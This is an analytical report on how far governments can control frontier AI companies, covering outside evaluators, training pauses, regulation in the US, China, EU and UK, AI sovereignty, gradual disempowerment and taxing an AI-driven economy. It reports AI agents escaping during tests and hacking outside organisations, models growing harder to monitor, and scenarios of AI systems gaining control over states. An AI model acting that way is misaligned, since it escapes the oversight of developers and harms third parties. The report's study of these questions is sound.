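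Companies also decided which outsiders could watch them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the four organizations to delay publication.

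These evaluators may learn more about the companies' internal models than most government officials do, but they lack the legal authority of bank examiners. A bank can't send examiners away because it dislikes their findings. An AI company could decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator, and the public might not learn why.

A dispute at OpenAI illustrates how outside evaluation can depend on a company's rules. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts who is right, but other employees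 may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

One interpretation of these events is that companies control the pace of AI. They chose when to pause and when to resume, and no official is known to have ordered any of the pauses in training. OpenAI's broadest pause began nine days before the White House pledge. Nothing in the executive order would have stopped the companies from continuing.

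Companies may also have restrained themselves because they expected the government to act if they didn't. All of these pauses came after the June order against Anthropic, and Congress was considering bills that would let officials block dangerous models. A company that shows it can stop by itself has a better argument against such laws and avoids the risk that officials will impose a cruder restriction at a worse time.

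The threat of government action explains companies' decisions about releasing models better than their decisions about training them. The US government had taken a finished product off the market, but it had never stopped a training run, and it is unclear which existing law would have let it do so quickly. Companies also had their own reasons to pause, since a model that escapes onto the internet can harm customers and expose the developer to lawsuits. The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies still decide how fast to train models, though no government has tested whether it could overrule them.

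A clearer case would be a company that resumed training after officials asked it to wait. If officials could then make it stop, governments would have much more power over development than they have shown so far. If a company kept up a costly pause after politicians lost interest, that would suggest its own judgment mattered more than the threat of regulation.

### Using AI inside government

Governments could also act faster by using AI themselves. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, argues that states which rebuild their bureaucracies around AI will make better decisions sooner and gain influence over others. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025), he argues that China, India and parts of the European Union are well placed to do this because they already run effective digital services. He thinks the United States leads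 in AI but has no clear idea of what an AI-enabled bureaucracy should look like.

Most of McBride's examples concern digital identity, data exchange and online services. They show that governments can adopt technology on a large scale, but overseeing a frontier developer takes different skills. A government with excellent online services may still have no staff who understand how a model behaved in a test.

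Evidence from cybersecurity shows more directly that AI can add to a government's skills. AISI put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the institute's hardest network at $168. An agency could use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own systems far more often than it could afford to hire human experts. AI could also help a small testing office read logs, write new test questions and check a company's safety report against the office's own experiments. Experts would still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the AI's answers.

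But the best tools come from the companies that governments most need to oversee. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier may refuse some uses, and the June order showed that one part of the government can suddenly take a model away from everyone else. Engin and colleagues argue that a state that governs with AI but depends on private compute and data has secured neither the ability nor the legitimacy to govern well. An office that used a company's model to inspect that company would also have to consider whether the model might miss or hide something.

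Open-weight models would make governments less dependent. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw them later. McBride imagines Europe and India offering such models to other countries if the United States keeps its best ones to itself, though he expects them to lag behind American models. By the estimates above, a government relying on open-weight models in 2026 would be using tools at least two or three months older than those of the companies it oversees. The gap is perhaps larger for models that those companies keep private.

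## How leverage differs between the United States, China, Europe and other states

The US government could take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no frontier AI company on their territory. They have to influence foreign ones by controlling access to their markets or to supplies the companies need, or by persuading the US or Chinese government.

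| Government | Frontier companies at home | World AI compute, May 2025 | Population | Main legal tools | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others | About 75 percent | 340 million | Export controls, government purchasing | Took a finished model off the market |
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, some months behind | About 15 percent | 1.4 billion | Registration of AI services, exit bans, reviews of foreign deals | Reversed an American takeover |
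| European Union | Mistral, further behind | Part of the remaining tenth | 450 million | Inspections, withdrawals and fines under the AI Act | Requests for information |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns | Part of the remaining tenth | 69 million | No power to demand access to closed models | Tests with developers' consent |
| Most other states | None | Very little | Mostly small | Power to block a service at home | A few temporary bans |

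American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. Tran (2026) cites this number in *Who Can Change Course?*, in a review of research on AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. But Tran also points out that a few large companies provide much of the cloud computing and model access that American public agencies use, and that customers often lack the expertise to inspect these services or leave them. So although the United States has the most AI on its territory, its government can still depend heavily on the companies that own it.

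### How China controls its AI companies

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services. Under a technical standard, developers should test a model on at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it is not supposed to answer.

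China already requires approval before AI is launched, as Schiff's bill would in the United States. But the Chinese rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. Like the American executive order, they barely cover a company that doesn't release its best model.

The strongest evidence of Chinese power in 2026 is that China blocked the sale of a company that had already moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent that can write apps and do market research, began in Beijing and later moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus and promised that the company would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. On April 27, 2026, China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from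 acquiring AI startup Manus*).

Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, and Meta said the deal was entirely lawful. But in August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Both companies had wanted the deal, so this outcome meets the test of decisiveness.

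The law firm O'Melveny concludes that a Chinese company can't escape the country's regulators by moving its headquarters if its founders, core technology or research facilities still have ties to the mainland. Meta also had a financial reason to avoid a dispute with those regulators, because advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in revenue in 2024.

Under rules that took effect on September 15, 2026, Chinese officials can also bar citizens from leaving the country for endangering "industrial or technological security" or breaking the rules on technology exports. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who warned that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

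Bloomberg had reported that Chinese officials were limiting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In late September, it then reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій*, 2026). American export law can punish researchers for taking controlled technology abroad, but it normally doesn't let officials keep them in the country. If AI companies still depend on a small number of researchers, the power to stop them from leaving is one of the strongest levers any government has.

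The Chinese government has overruled its companies on chips too. In July 2025, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, although several had planned to buy tens of thousands. Companies short of compute had to give up these chips, partly so that domestic chipmakers would have customers.

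State money probably matters less for the largest companies. China set up a national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone plans to invest over three years. The government also doesn't need to own much of a company to influence it. State bodies have bought 1 percent stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat.

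Even so, Chinese officials may not know what their companies are doing. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing Chinese companies of misusing its models and alleging that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive user data to Claude. China's internet regulator then started investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. If the regulator first learned of this from an American competitor, it had not known where the two companies' user data went, despite its legal powers over them.

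### Whether control weakens Chinese innovation

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, thinks this control will slow innovation in China. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central direction works well for improving a technology people already understand. When nobody knows which new approach will succeed, a country needs many independent groups trying different ones, because planners lack the local knowledge to choose between them.

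The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, but its centrally managed electronics city, Zelenograd, couldn't keep up with Silicon Valley. Japan and much of Western Europe used close coordination to catch up with the United States after the Second World War, then struggled when the most important innovations moved to software.

Frey sees the same danger in China, where licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable companies. Provinces experiment less, and officials chase crude targets such as the number of patents. He cites DeepSeek as an innovative company whose lack of strong political connections leaves it exposed if officials turn against it. A year after his essay, officials were restricting travel by DeepSeek's staff and investigating how the company handled data.

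Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Frey also supported his case with language models' poor scores on a reasoning test called ARC, but later models have done far better on it.

But his account of history is compatible with a small gap, since he thinks coordinated economies are good at catching up. A Chinese company taking the lead and keeping it would be stronger evidence against him. Bloomberg sees a risk that talented people will start leaving China early in their careers, before the travel limits apply to them, which would support his view.

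Frey's argument suggests that China's companies would fall behind, so the Chinese government would have less influence over what AI does in the rest of the world, even if it still controlled those companies. He has a similar worry about the United States, where a few large companies dominate the market and lobby for rules that protect them.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU has no leading AI company, but it has a large market and a law written to use that market as leverage. The AI Act covers foreign companies if they offer AI in the EU or if people there use their AI's output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

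Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access their models to evaluate them, order changes and have models taken off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the maximum would be about $10 billion.

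The EU has postponed some of the Act's duties, though mostly ones that matter little to frontier developers.

| Duty or power | Start |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models document them; those with the most capable models also assess risks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission can enforce these duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Companies tell people when they are dealing with AI and label deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
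| Developers put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 |

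The high-risk rules will depend largely on national authorities, which are not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for market supervision.

Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the investigation the first test of the rules. There was some doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

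The doubt is serious because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The Commission could reply that the test stopped being internal once it reached another company's systems. If OpenAI won that argument, European law would have much the same gap as American and Chinese rules.

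In November, the Commission sent both companies more questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a news report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

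Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. LawAI says OpenAI informed the AI Office. In either case, European officials found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it. They then had the legal power to demand answers, while American officials had no comparable law.

The EU has little power over a company that would rather withhold a product from Europe than follow EU rules. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. Any AI company can do the same, and Europeans then lose access to the model while development continues elsewhere. Fining an American company could also bring the EU into conflict with the US government. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act,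 which is separate from the EU's AI Act. Later that month, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

### The United Kingdom's early access

The UK has less legal power over frontier developers than the EU but often gets access to their models sooner, because the developers agree to let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move work elsewhere if British rules became too strict.

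On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may be approaching a point where it improves itself with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes what he wants from this "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027:

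- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but he did not announce any way to compel them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants to settle international principles before introducing a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

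The UK government has committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI and defending public services against attacks, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has also offered other countries the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This could give the UK influence, because most governments can't test a frontier model themselves and might rely on British results to decide whether to allow it. But that influence depends on access to models, which developers can withdraw. If a company wanted to release a model that AISI considered dangerous, Burnham could warn the public and other governments, but the UK has no law designed to stop the release.

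### States with neither companies nor chips

The United States cut foreign citizens off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without involving their governments in the decision, and most foreign users had to wait until the controls ended to regain access. The immediate harm was probably small, because few people could have come to depend on models that were three days old. Losing a model that a country's hospitals or tax office had used for a year would do much more harm.

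According to Tran, an agency that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its identity and monitoring systems, rebuild any models it has customised and retrain its staff. It may have full legal authority over the service but no practical way to change suppliers.

For this reason, Tran argues that a list of national data centres and models is a poor measure of sovereignty. A government must also be able to notice a problem, report it to someone with the power to act, and have a workable alternative. Tran imagines one hospital where a committee can order a harmful AI system switched off but there is no safe replacement. In another, changing suppliers is easy but nobody has to consider complaints, a problem that buying more chips would not solve.

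Tran's review covers 72 works and compares the United States, China and France. Tran found plenty of information about their resources and official plans, but few records that follow a complaint through to a correction. The works are mostly in English and Tran did not select them systematically, so the shortage of such records may be partly due to which works were chosen.

"Sovereign AI" programmes mostly buy computing capacity, local-language models and cloud services under domestic control. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) examines several of them. India's programme has a budget of about $1.14 billion and supports public computing and models for Indian languages. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN develops Arabic models. The United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42 towards an "AI-native government" by 2027. The Indian programme's entire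 budget is about one 250th of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone, so it can't plausibly make India a frontier AI developer.

Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a mixture of control over data, compute, AI models and the values those models follow. In their formulas, control over AI models depends partly on direct spending and partly on a country's data capacity multiplied by its compute capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.9 for data and 0.1 for compute gets only 0.09 from the multiplication, while one that scores 0.5 for each gets 0.25. They conclude that India should invest in data and compute together. The formulas are assumptions, but they illustrate why a country with excellent data can still depend on foreign models.

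Most of these programmes depend on imported chips. The programmes still offer some protection, because chips a country already has keep working after an export ban. A government that ran an open-weight model in its own data centre could keep essential services going for years.

Smaller states can also block a product at home. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company added safeguards. Larger governments were also putting pressure on the company, so the two bans alone may not have been decisive. The bans limited what people in Indonesia and Malaysia could easily use, but neither government had similar control over how the company trained its next model.

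### Agreements between governments

An agreement could let governments use powers they already have but don't want to use alone. Cheng and Katzke expect that the United States won't slow its own companies unless China slows its own. Each government would still have to make its companies comply. China could probably do this by administrative order, while the US government might need a new law.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful even if the two countries agree to no limits on AI, since a military that detects an attack by an escaped AI agent might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the other country.

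Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

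Two years earlier, in November 2024, the White House had published a narrower view shared by Biden and Xi, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, and the statement had no means of verification. The wider promise that Bessent described would affect drones, targeting and cyber operations, where both militaries have strong reasons to let AI act quickly. Without a written text, the two governments could disagree about whether a person who approves a hundred targets in a minute counts as being involved.

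To set a binding limit on training, the American and Chinese governments would have to decide how much compute or which capabilities to restrict, let each other check compliance, and agree on what happens after a violation. Satellites can find large data centres, as they did at Horinger, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. The two countries' 2026 statements settle none of this. They suggest that both leaders see a reason to talk, but are very weak evidence that either would restrain companies at home.

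Other governments are trying to broaden the talks. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. If many countries required the same tests before letting a model into their markets, withholding the model from all of them would cost a company much more than withholding it from one.

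### Which governments the evidence concerns

Almost all the evidence that governments can overrule AI companies comes from the United States and China. Leung's history covers only the United States, and the June directive and the court rulings on Anthropic are also American. China's actions are the only comparable evidence from elsewhere, and its government faces fewer constraints from courts, voters and rival officials. The finding that governments can stop an AI product can therefore be applied with any confidence only to these two countries.

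The EU may join the United States and China as a government with strong leverage over AI. Its laws give it powers that the US government lacks, but it hasn't yet used them to make a frontier company do anything costly. If it ordered a company to withdraw a popular American model and the company complied despite objections from Washington, that would be good evidence of European power. If the Commission found a serious violation and then backed down, the AI Act would look much weaker than its text suggests.

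Most other governments have never been decisive over how companies build AI. They can influence how people use AI within their borders, and perhaps how much of the income from it they can tax. Even this influence could depend on Washington or Beijing if public services run on foreign models that either government can cut off.

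## Economic models of the state after AI does most of the work

Governments today need people for almost everything they do. Workers provide most of the tax revenue, soldiers and police officers carry out orders, and officials and judges apply the law. If AI systems generated most of the income, did most of the fighting and ran most government offices, a government could manage without most of its citizens' cooperation. That would change where the state gets its revenue and whom it has to keep satisfied.

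### Three ways that states depend on citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people's interests largely because they need people's help, and that elections are only part of the reason. A government that needs skilled workers has a motive to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a motive to give them rights. AI could make states less dependent on people for tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system.

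Income taxes give governments a reason to care whether people are healthy and productive. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, a government would lose much less by neglecting schools or taking away people's rights.

Security forces limit governments in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks the army overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. AI could replace many soldiers and other members of the security forces, and it could also make surveillance good enough for a government to stop a protest before it started.

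The legal system needs people to write, interpret and enforce laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of this work, and worry that law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI. That worry seems less convincing than the rest of their argument, since most people already need a lawyer in court and a good AI adviser could be cheaper. The loss of officials' discretion is more worrying, because an official who thinks an order is illegal can delay it, leak it or resign.

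Every government has a reason to automate, because a country that kept people in jobs that AI did better could fall behind its rivals. All of this could therefore happen without anyone conspiring to bring it about.

The argument mainly implies that citizens would become weaker. A government with AI soldiers, AI tax inspectors and a huge income from AI could be more decisive than any government today, including against companies. It would become weaker only if someone else controlled its income or the systems it depended on.

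The owners of AI companies could gain control over government revenue. The United States has well over 100 million taxpayers, and none of them can threaten the budget alone. A government that got most of its money from five companies would have to worry about losing any one of them.

AI systems could also gain control without any owner intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the current law is. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a January 2025 essay that owning capital wouldn't protect people from losing control to AI. Europe's landed aristocrats were rich when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost influence to people who knew how to run the new industries. Millidge expects the owners of an AI economy to lose influence in the same way to the AI systems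 that manage their wealth.

### The intelligence curse

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the effects of AI to those of oil. Countries with valuable resources sometimes end up with worse government or slower growth than their wealth would suggest, and economists call this the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on powerful people everywhere, because they will be able to get rich without investing in anyone else.

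In Drago and Laine's account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then replace increasingly senior employees as AI improves. Workers lose their bargaining power, and governments find that AI brings in more revenue than people do. Drago and Laine want society to prevent AI catastrophes, which would give governments an excuse to centralise power. They also want it to develop AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the pressure on them grows.

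The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have provided citizens with public jobs, health care and cheap fuel, but citizens there lack political power. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years.

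Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. But many oil states were autocracies before they produced oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined countries over a much longer period, in some cases starting before production began, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

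Norway is the most famous exception. By the time companies found oil in its waters in 1969, it had a competent civil service and more than half a century of universal suffrage. The state now takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax and saves much of the income in a fund worth about $2 trillion. Norway is still a healthy democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state gets a lot of money from sources other than its citizens.

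Norway's oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes on work and spending, so the government still needs its people. It also still relies on human soldiers, judges and tax officials. Norway is therefore decent evidence that a democracy can cope with a large new source of income, but weak evidence that a democracy can cope when it no longer needs its people.

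The Gulf states also need human security forces, which often include foreigners. Every oil state has depended on people in this way. AI could end that dependence, so its effect on citizens could be much worse than that of oil. However, most frontier AI companies are in the United States, which was a democracy long before it had an AI industry.

### Replies to the argument

AI may not replace most workers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that much human work will consist of controlling AI, governments will still need people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of US output that goes to workers has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century. The shift away from human labour that they describe has therefore hardly begun, and the present behaviour of governments can't yet confirm or refute their argument.

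Pensioners in rich democracies are good evidence against the idea that governments respond only to people who produce something. They do little paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the soldiers who would have to enforce an end to elections have parents who are or will be pensioners. If almost nobody worked or served in the military, citizens would have fewer such allies.

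In a February 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that some common objections work like a shell game, in which the object is always under a different cup. People who hear that workers will lose economic power often answer that the state will support them. Asked what will keep the state on the side of citizens, they point to voters or culture, although AI may be weakening these too.

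Others reply that AI systems which do what people want will help people keep their influence. A citizen with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could notice a harmful clause in a bill that no human voter would have read. This reply is stronger than the shell-game answer, but a government that kept the most capable AI for itself could probably outmanoeuvre citizens who had only older models.

### What a government could tax

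Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, have worked out in the most detail how governments could raise money once AI does most of the work. Their paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) starts with an economy in which people still do most of the spending but less and less of the work.

They first calculate the most a government could raise by taxing wages. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, wages make up the remaining 1 − α. People also work less when taxes on work rise, and ε measures how strongly they respond. The highest possible revenue from wages, as a share of output, is

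(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, for example, a government could raise at most 46 percent of output by taxing wages when wages make up 60 percent of income. If wages make up 20 percent, the maximum falls to 18 percent and requires a wage tax of 91 percent. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25 percent of output today. The maximum revenue from taxing wages approaches zero as their share of income does.

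Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A permanent consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent sales tax reduces what wages and savings can buy by 20 percent. Owners of AI companies pay a consumption tax whenever they spend their profits, but unlike a yearly tax on the ordinary return to capital, it doesn't discourage them from saving. By the paper's rough estimate, a consumption tax of 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes.

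Economists also like taxes on rents, which are returns above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. A landowner with the only good site for a data centre will accept a high tax, because no other use of the land would be more profitable. Radio spectrum, satellite orbits and monopolies can also produce rents. In practice, it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

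The model covers a single closed economy, so companies in it can't move anything abroad. In reality, some tax bases can move abroad much more easily than others.

| Tax base | Effect of AI replacing workers | How easily it can leave the country |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Shrink as a share of income | With difficulty, since most people stay near their families |
| Consumption | Lasts as long as people do the spending | With difficulty, since the tax applies where the buyer lives |
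| Company profits | Grow | Easily on paper |
| Compute | Grows | Existing data centres stay, but companies can build the next ones elsewhere |
| Land and radio spectrum | Probably become more valuable | Not at all |

Irwin and colleagues explain that multinational AI companies can transfer software and other intangible property to an affiliate in a low-tax country and record their profits there. The government of the country where the customers live then collects little tax on those profits. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, which should have reduced the benefit of shifting profits. But in January 2026, after pressure from the US government, the countries exempted American groups from the tax's main cross-border rules.

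Capital could become even more mobile if AI replaces workers. A factory that needs no local staff can go almost anywhere with land and electricity. For this reason, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that governments might have to coordinate taxes on capital internationally. The United States needs such an agreement less than most countries do, because the leading companies are already there and it taxes some of their foreign income.

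### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, so it collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners.

| Case | Wages | Taxable capital income | Tax rate on capital | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 15% | 24 |
| Wages fall to a fifth of income | 20 | 80 | 15% | 18 |
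| The government raises the capital tax | 20 | 80 | 22.5% | 24 |
| A quarter of capital income leaves | 20 | 60 | 30% | 24 |
| Output doubles at the old tax rates | 40 | 160 | 15% | 36 |

Revenue falls by a quarter when income moves from workers to owners, because the government taxes owners at a lower rate. It could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital from 15 to 22.5 percent, which is well within the range of existing corporate taxes. If owners respond by recording a quarter of their income abroad, the rate has to rise to 30 percent. A rate that high might push more income abroad, though many countries have taxed companies at similar rates.

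If AI doubles output from 100 to 200 and tax rates stay the same, government revenue rises from 24 to 36. Revenue falls from 24 to 18 percent of the economy, but it buys 50 percent more if prices don't change. A state can therefore be richer than ever and still become smaller relative to companies.

Workers do worse than the government in this last case. Their take-home pay falls from 42 to 28, while owners' income after tax rises from 34 to 136. Even if the government gave workers all of its extra 12 in revenue, they would be slightly worse off than before in an economy twice the size, and almost a third of their income would come from the state.

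The outcome depends on whether growth or the shift away from wages comes first. If AI replaced workers quickly but output grew slowly, the government would have to support many more people with less money. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the income tax, the welfare state and the value-added tax were all responses to major economic changes, and that some of them came late. Governments that already have a good consumption tax would have less to set up, but the United States, unusually for a rich country, has no national one.

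### When AI owns the capital

Consumption taxes work poorly if there is little consumption to tax. This could happen if the owners of a few enormous AI companies spent a tiny share of their profits and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems controlled the capital and used it for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from that entity.

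In one model, taxing the AI's capital is like harvesting from a growing tree. If people take more this year, the tree grows less and they get less later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate on the capital is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take about 4 percent a year. The rate rises to about 11 percent in a version where people care more about steady consumption and the capital grows quickly, because they can take more now.

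The model is useful for deciding how much a government should collect, but it assumes that the government can collect it. The AI entity never hides its wealth, lobbies for a lower rate or refuses to pay. A government that could collect 4 percent a year from the owner of all the world's capital would clearly still be decisive, so the model can't help settle whether governments will remain decisive.

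### Redistribution as a lever

Taxes can influence what companies build as well as raise money. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which found that a tax on robots could lead companies to invest in technology that makes workers more productive. Such a tax works only while workers are still worth employing, so governments would have to use it early.

Paying out the money also gives governments influence over citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic leverage over them as they lose their leverage over it. Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue, is a small example. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to reduce a budget deficit. The state's supreme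 court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature and governor decide each year how much to pay.

Alaskans could still punish politicians at the next election for cutting their dividend. They also had jobs, so losing $1,000 didn't make them dependent on the governor's goodwill. A person whose whole income came from such a dividend would have much more reason to fear an official who could reduce it. Equal payments that everyone receives by law would be harder to use as a threat than payments with conditions.

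### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that charged a customer $1 for using a model would owe the government another 10 cents. The government would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies or data centres could still get some of the revenue.

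Companies might under-report how many tokens they process to lower their tax. Under the proposal, the cloud providers that run the models would check the reported counts for the government. They would first test a count from outside the system. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself. This gives a government a practical way to collect the tax, but it relies on large cloud companies to police an industry in which several of them sell their own models.

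Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax only to final consumers, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to discourage productive investment. A chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. This exemption makes economic sense, but it conflicts with another purpose of the tax, to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. A company that replaced some of its accountants with AI would pay payroll taxes on the rest but no token tax on the AI. The government would have to rely on a general consumption tax to tax the value the AI created.

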